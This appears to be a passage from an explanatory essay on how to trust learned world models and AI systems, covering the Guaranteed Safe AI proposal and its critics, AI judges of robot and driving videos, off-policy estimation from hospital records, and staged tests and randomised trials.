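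As Shen and Chou note, these guarantees apply to the learned dynamics. The calculation for the ball proves that the model's ball stops between 1.20 and 1.30 metres, but the real ball stops between 0.96 and 1.04. To cover the real ball, the engineer has to allow for errors in the model. If the loss of speed could be anywhere from 7% to 11% per step, the ball stops between 0.87 and 1.49 metres. This range includes the real stopping distances but extends beyond the edge of the table at 1.1 metres, so the engineer can't prove that the ball stays on the table.

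### The proposal to prove AI systems safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs of this kind for AI systems in general. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The world model may consist of handwritten equations. The paper ranks a trained black-box simulator, like many of the models in the robot experiments, only one level above having no world model. Higher levels include causal models that experts have fully audited and models proved to follow from the laws of physics.

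They mainly argue that tests can find failures but cannot rule them out. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

The main objection to proofs is that a proof about a model applies to the world only if the model describes the world accurately. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the spacecraft would land. By one analysis that Dickson cites, about 80% of the risk of failure in Mars missions comes from causes other than software.

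Biology is even harder to model. Dickson writes that the leading cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell, and that predicting the harm from a new virus could require simulating a human body for years. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the necessary models would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this, and their proposal allows for an imperfect model as long as the guarantee accounts for the imperfection. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this minimum is 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. LeCun's argument against language models uses the same expression, but he treats it as the actual chance of success rather than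 a minimum. Martinez Suñe similarly replies to Dickson that the proposal aims for a measurable limit on risk and doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues that the model need not be exact as long as it includes everything that could happen. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Allowing the ball to lose between 7% and 11% of its speed works the same way and has the same drawback. A range wide enough to include every way a patient might respond to a drug may be too wide to prove any treatment safe.

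Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because an agent needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong.

Omohundro, another co-author, replies to the biological objection by narrowing the task. A DNA synthesis machine could accept only sequences from a list approved by a safety board. The proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else, so nobody would have to simulate a human body. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

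Ammann adds that software should compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs, and switch to a backup if the two don't match. This monitoring is useful because it tests the assumptions behind the proof. One critic in the comments calls the proposal "vaporware" and objects that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The critic is right that the guarantee is conditional on those assumptions.

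Later work has concentrated on areas where the assumptions are easier to state. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed and Ammann now leads, originally aimed to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the programme had moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for proofs, and that its first applications would be in cybersecurity. The stated reasons were that AI had progressed faster than expected and that international agreement on the original scheme had become less likely. Software also suits the method better than medicine does, because people wrote the rules that a computer follows. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

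### Asking an AI to judge the result

There may be no simple formula for deciding whether a robot in a video has successfully folded a towel, so developers often ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input.

*WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with human labels on 468 robot clips. The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, agreed with people 74.4% of the time and had an F1 score of 69.5%. Two judges labeled too many clips as successes, and another labeled too many as failures. Combining judges did not solve the problem.

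Averaging the scores of judges with opposite biases may not produce a useful score. If one judge calls every clip a success and another calls every clip a failure, their average score is 50% for every clip. If half the clips are successful, this average is unbiased overall, but it doesn't help identify the successful ones. Most of the judges in the study were small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

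Khose and colleagues also used software that tracks each object and counts those that appear or vanish without a counterpart in the real video. By this measure, the video model Cosmos Predict2 ranked first of five models on one set of robot recordings and last on another. On the first set, it had fewer of these errors than its successor, Predict2.5. Robot policies built on Predict2 also succeeded more often in a simulator, at 95% compared with 87% for those built on Predict2.5. With only one pair of models, the link between fewer errors and better policies could be a coincidence.

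In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) got much better results from an AI judge. They ran eight robot policies in a world model and had GPT-4o score 4,186 videos. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with their scores on real robots. The work took about 100 hours on a single high-end chip.

The two results are compatible. Jeon and colleagues averaged roughly 500 videos per policy, so errors on individual videos could largely even out. A bias that affects all policies alike also doesn't change their order. They asked the judge for a score from 0 to 5 instead of a yes or no, so if an object vanished after the robot had picked it up, the policy still got credit for the part it had completed. The graded score raised the rank correlation with the real results from 0.922 to 0.970.

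Jeon and colleagues then edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft and a nuclear facility, and ran the policies again. The correlation was still 0.970, which they take as a sign that the method could test robots before deployment in such places. But they compared the new scores with the same real results as before, which came from ordinary settings. The agreement shows that the policies rank similarly in both sets of videos, which could happen because the world model predicts that objects in a spacecraft behave as they would in a kitchen.

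Researchers use language models to judge text in the same way. Onweller and colleagues used one to judge whether pages supported claims, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions. If the judge and the model it grades have learned the same falsehood, the judge may approve the error.

### Grading the evidence for a driving simulator

When developers test a driving policy inside a world model, they use an unverified program as the judge of another. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels of evidence, adapted from the rules for conventional simulators:

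- The video looks real.
- The predicted world responds to the policy's actions.
- Predictions match reality within declared conditions and a declared length of time, and the simulator refuses to judge anything outside them.
- Engineers can tell whether a failure came from the policy or the simulator.
- Results in the simulator agree with results on the road.

A model has to pass each level before passing the next one counts. A result inside the model is full evidence of safety only if the model has passed the last level.

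They applied the lower levels to two models, Vista and Epona. Each generated 400 clips in response to commands for eight manoeuvres, such as a left curve or a stop. A separate network then estimated the path the car followed in each clip.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Clips that showed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
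| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Clips that ended within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Time until the average error exceeded half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced better images but followed commands worse, so a developer who chose by appearance would have picked the wrong simulator. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 22 metres in 1.6 seconds and 44 metres in 3.2 seconds, neither of which is long enough to judge most journeys.

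Both models respond to actions, which satisfies the second level, but neither meets more than part of the third. Neither model detects and refuses unfamiliar conditions, and the time limits in the table come from comparing the video with the command, not with how a real car would have moved. The network that estimated the paths had an average error of 0.77 metres on real videos. The two models show that good images and poor control can occur together, but two are too few to show how often this happens.

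*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that developers' safety claims should concern the decisions that follow from a model's predictions, and should name the setting, rollout length and model version tested.

### Estimating a new policy's value from old data

A hospital that wants to know whether a new treatment policy would help can first reuse its records. Suppose doctors treated 20% of a group of similar patients, and a new policy would treat 60%. The hospital can give each treated patient a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each untreated patient a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If 16 of 20 treated patients and 40 of 80 untreated patients recovered, the estimated recovery rate under the new policy is

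(16 × 3 + 40 × 0.5) / 100 = 68%,

compared with 56% under the old one. No patient has to take a risk, and the main cost is analysis. But like the adjustment for severity, the estimate can be wrong if doctors acted on something they didn't record, and it has a gap wherever they never took an action that the new policy would choose. Oefinger and colleagues point out that learned driving simulators have the same gap, because human drivers rarely take many of the actions that a policy under test may select.

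Longer plans widen the gap. If doctors choose between two treatments with equal probability at each of ten decisions, only one patient in 1,024 will follow any particular plan throughout, so a database of 10,000 patients would contain about ten who did. Old chatbot conversations are an even worse guide to a new language model, because the new model will almost never write exactly the same long answer as the old one.

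### Staged tests and randomised trials

The next stage is to run the model without acting on its output. A hospital can store each forecast, hide it from the doctors, and compare it with what happens. This comparison measures accuracy on new patients, and the hidden forecast can't change the outcome it predicts. It doesn't show whether patients would benefit if doctors saw the forecast.

After that, the hospital or carmaker can let the system act in a small, supervised setting and expand its use if nothing goes wrong. This takes a lot of testing when failures are rare. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a car which drives a million miles without needing help probably fails less than once per million miles. That is too generous, because a car that fails exactly once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95%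 confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that the result may stop holding if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars.

A randomised trial can show whether using the model helps. If chance decides which patients' doctors see its advice, the two groups will be alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. This deals with the confounding that caused errors in the patient models. It also exposes harmful self-fulfilling forecasts, because the group without the advice shows what happens in its absence. The method doesn't depend on how the software works, so it can test a chatbot as well as a dynamics model.

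The number of patients a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. In the earlier example of radiotherapy, following the model's forecasts reduced one-year survival from 55% to 45%. A trial with about 390 patients per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, a trial would need about 13,500 patients per group. If doctors who see the model's advice for some patients start to treat the others differently too, the hospital has to randomise whole wards, which usually takes even more patients.

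A trial measures the average effect of one version of a model at the sites that took part. It doesn't show that the forecast for any one patient was right, and a large update to the model may require a new trial.
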